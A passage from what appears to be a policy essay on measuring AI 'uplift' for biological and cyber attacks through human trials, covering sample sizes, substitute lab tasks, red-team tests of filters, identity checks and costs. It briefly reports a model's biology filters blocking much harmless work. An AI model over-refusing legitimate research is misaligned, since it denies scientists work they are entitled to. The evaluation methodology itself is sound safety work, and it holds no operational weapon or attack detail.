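| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 20% to 40% | about 80 |
| STEM bachelor's degree | 1% to 11% | about 85 |
| Everybody else | 0.1% to 1% | about 1,050 |

The approximation is rough when success is this rare, and a more exact method would require somewhat more people in the last two rows. Even so, detecting a tenfold relative gain among complete beginners would take more than 2,000 participants, because nearly all of them would fail with or without AI. Measuring progress through the steps may be the only affordable option for beginners, while trials of people with more training can measure complete success.

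A crossover study, in which each person attempts one task with AI and another without it, needs even fewer people. If 25% of the biologists with doctorates succeeded only with AI and 5% only without it, AI would raise their success rate by the same 20 percentage points. The study would then need about 51 people, compared with about 160 in two separate groups. Each person would have to do two long tasks, but the researchers would still run only about 100 attempts instead of 160.

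### Biology needs trained people in a laboratory

Biological evaluations should mostly test half-trained people, biologists and small teams doing practical work. Written tests have already shown that AI can improve people's knowledge and plans, and the main uncertainty is whether that leads to success in the lab. Testing trained users would probably also give an earlier warning than testing novices.

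In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. This does not show that the scientists meant to build a weapon, or how much Claude had helped them. But it is a reason to test how much a model adds to what trained people can already do.

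Evaluations have to stay within legal and safety limits, so researchers can use harmless materials that demand similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did when they modelled the making of a virus. These substitute tasks leave out some obstacles, such as getting restricted materials and avoiding the police, which analysts would have to estimate separately. A substitute may also be easier than the real task, so a high success rate would be a reason for caution but wouldn't prove that the same people could make a weapon.

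Such trials cannot keep up with every model, as METR has warned. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. An eight-week biological trial started on the day of the announcement would have been less than half finished by then.

Companies could combine slow trials with quick tests. Under its framework, OpenAI already plans frequent automated evaluations and occasional "deeper dives" to check them, and Google sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. A laboratory trial could show which score on a quick test corresponds to a real gain among trained users, and companies could treat that score as a warning until the next trial. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and human trials on that schedule would be more realistic than trials for every release.

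Companies should also decide in advance which result would trigger stronger safeguards. For example, the trigger could be a gain of at least 10 percentage points on the whole chain in any group. Anthropic changed its scoring threshold before the Mythos Preview trial, and a company that can change its threshold shortly before a test can avoid an inconvenient result without hiding any data.

### Hacking needs tests of models, attacks and repairs

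For hacking, companies should test models alone as well as with people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra reached the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Someone who controls such a model may need little skill, so comparing beginners with experts would miss much of the danger.

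But testing a model alone can also understate what people do with it, as it did in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Companies should therefore give the same test network to the model, to beginners and to experienced hackers. Yu's trial took eight hours per person, so a company could run a similar one for each major model, which it could not do with weeks of laboratory work.

The tests themselves need protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter security to Astra and an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says Astra had no part in that breach. The company still moved its strongest models into isolated test environments with restricted network access and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new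 rules. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers, whose security may be weaker than its own.

Real attacks provide evidence that tests cannot. Investigators who help victims could draw a random sample of break-ins and record the attacker's apparent skill, the part AI played and the damage. This would allow a better comparison of attackers than a company's most notable cases. Investigators see the damage but often can't see how the attacker used AI. AI companies can see that use but may not know what happened to the victim, so the two would have to match their records.

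Matching AI companies' records with investigators' records would also help estimate the total number of attacks, including those that both miss. Suppose companies know of 80 AI-assisted break-ins, investigators know of 50, and 10 are on both lists. The companies caught 10 of the investigators' 50 cases, which suggests that they catch about 20% of all break-ins. If their 80 cases are 20% of the total, there were about 400. This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If skilled attackers hide from both, the estimate of 400 is too low, and the error is largest for the attackers that companies know least about.

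Attackers' success also depends on how fast defenders repair their systems. Suppose attackers need three days to exploit a newly known flaw and a hospital needs 30 days to repair it, which leaves the hospital exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts only the attackers' time, to one day, exposure rises to 29 days. If AI also cuts the repair time to ten days, exposure falls to nine. A test of attackers alone would show that they had become three times as fast, but not that the hospital was better off.

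Google makes a similar argument. It recommends the same moderate protection for models that reach its cyber threshold, even though states might want to steal them, because it expects automated defence and other adaptation to limit the harm. This depends on how quickly defenders adapt, which evaluators could test by measuring how long organisations take to repair flaws that AI finds. They should report slow organisations separately, because large technology companies that repair flaws in hours could improve the average while small hospitals still take months.

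### Early access and identity checks

Letting defenders use a strong model before everyone else can help them. OpenAI says that such models should help defenders find and repair weaknesses "before attackers do". The hospital in the example takes 30 days to repair a weakness that attackers can exploit in one day, so it is exposed for 29 days. If it got access 28 days before attackers, it would be exposed for only one day. An organisation that took 90 days to make the repair would still be exposed for 61. Early access therefore helps most where staff have time to act on what the model finds, and some of the organisations most at risk don't have staff with that time.

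Defenders need a longer head start in biology than in software, because a company can send out a software repair in days, while a new vaccine or disease-detection system takes much longer to develop and distribute. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme the company announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers build defences against biological threats and pandemics. OpenAI argues that societies need such tools to become more resilient faster than AI adds risk. Whether they can is an open question, and counting the developers who get access would not answer it. It would be better to measure how much sooner a new test, treatment or warning system reached the public.

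Anthropic allows exemptions from its filters for some trusted users, and Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants for trusted access on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their intended use was beneficial. The second test matters because an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends. Bruce Ivins, the army researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed one.

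Predicting intent from a questionnaire or a personal profile would not work well. On Righetti's assumptions, the 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt about one attack every 22 years. If they all applied for access, a screening test that wrongly rejected 1% of honest applicants would turn away about 1,500 biologists and almost certainly catch no attacker. It makes more sense to confirm that applicants have a real job and a reason to use the model, then monitor what they do with it.

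Identity checks, like other controls on hosted models, would probably stop novices more often than capable groups. North Korea has placed workers with false identities at large American companies, and it might get some past an AI company's checks too. That is another reason to test what capable groups could do.

A company that offers different versions to different people should test each version with the people who can get it. Novices should test the public version with its filters on and try to get around them. Trained users should test the less restricted version. Some tests should also assume that someone has stolen access, because a company that tests only approved users will learn little about what a person who takes over an approved account could do.

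OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of the company's strongest hacking model, Astra, rather than limiting it to trusted users. The model was released as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful use. When a model is released this way, evaluators need to test its protections as well as its abilities, because a model that could help almost anyone hack may be safe enough if hardly anyone can get it to do so.

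### Cost, danger and the benefit to science

The main practical objection is cost. Hong's participants could each work for up to 156 hours. Paying 276 people for that many hours would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed $30 an hour. In a crossover study with 51 biologists, each spending 156 hours on each of two tasks, pay would come to about $1.6 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Laboratories, equipment and staff would add to both figures, and a study that covered every skill level, teams and different budgets would cost several times as much.

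These are large sums for a university but not for the biggest AI companies. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so companies do accept substantial costs for safety. They could also share a trial. Four companies that each ran the worked example separately would need 1,104 participants in total, but they would need only 690 if they compared all four models with the same group without AI. An independent organisation would have to run the shared trial so that no company could choose the tasks or hide a bad result.

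Recruiting experts could be harder than paying them. Experts vary so much that the results of a small trial may depend more on who joined than on AI, so the starting test and the crossover matter. Trained people may also refuse to work without AI for several weeks, as some programmers in METR's second trial did. A bonus might persuade some of them, but the biologists who rely on AI most would be the most likely to stay away, and a trial without them would probably underestimate AI's effect.

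A second objection is that the trial could itself be dangerous. It would teach hundreds of people useful laboratory skills, and its results could show an attacker which steps AI makes easier. Researchers can limit the first risk by screening participants and using tasks common in ordinary biology. They can limit the second by publishing success rates by skill level but keeping details of the steps private.

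Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's conclusions. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove dangerous details from its public risk reports if it discloses that something is missing. Anthropic promises a full outside review of reports with significant omissions only when they cover a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A report with important biological results removed would not automatically get such a review, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for one. Independent reviewers should see the full results of every uplift trial, whichever threshold the model has reached.

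The hardest objection to answer is that helping trained biologists is also one of AI's main benefits. If a model makes a virologist twice as productive, a trial will record a large gain whether the virologist is developing a vaccine or a weapon. A threshold based on any gain to experts would require companies to restrict their models just as they became useful to science.

Companies already face this trade-off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests its model blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred fields such as virology and toxicology. These restrictions will keep some medical researchers from using the model for their main work, and they may let through general laboratory advice that a weapons project also needs.

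Including ordinary research tasks in a trial alongside the stand-ins for dangerous work could help companies decide which requests to restrict. If AI helped trained people equally with both, refusing requests in one field would greatly hinder science and probably stop few attackers, who could ask for much of the same help by describing it differently. If it helped much more with a few steps that ordinary research seldom needs, companies could restrict those steps and leave the rest of biology open. Only scientists whose work includes those steps would then need trusted access.
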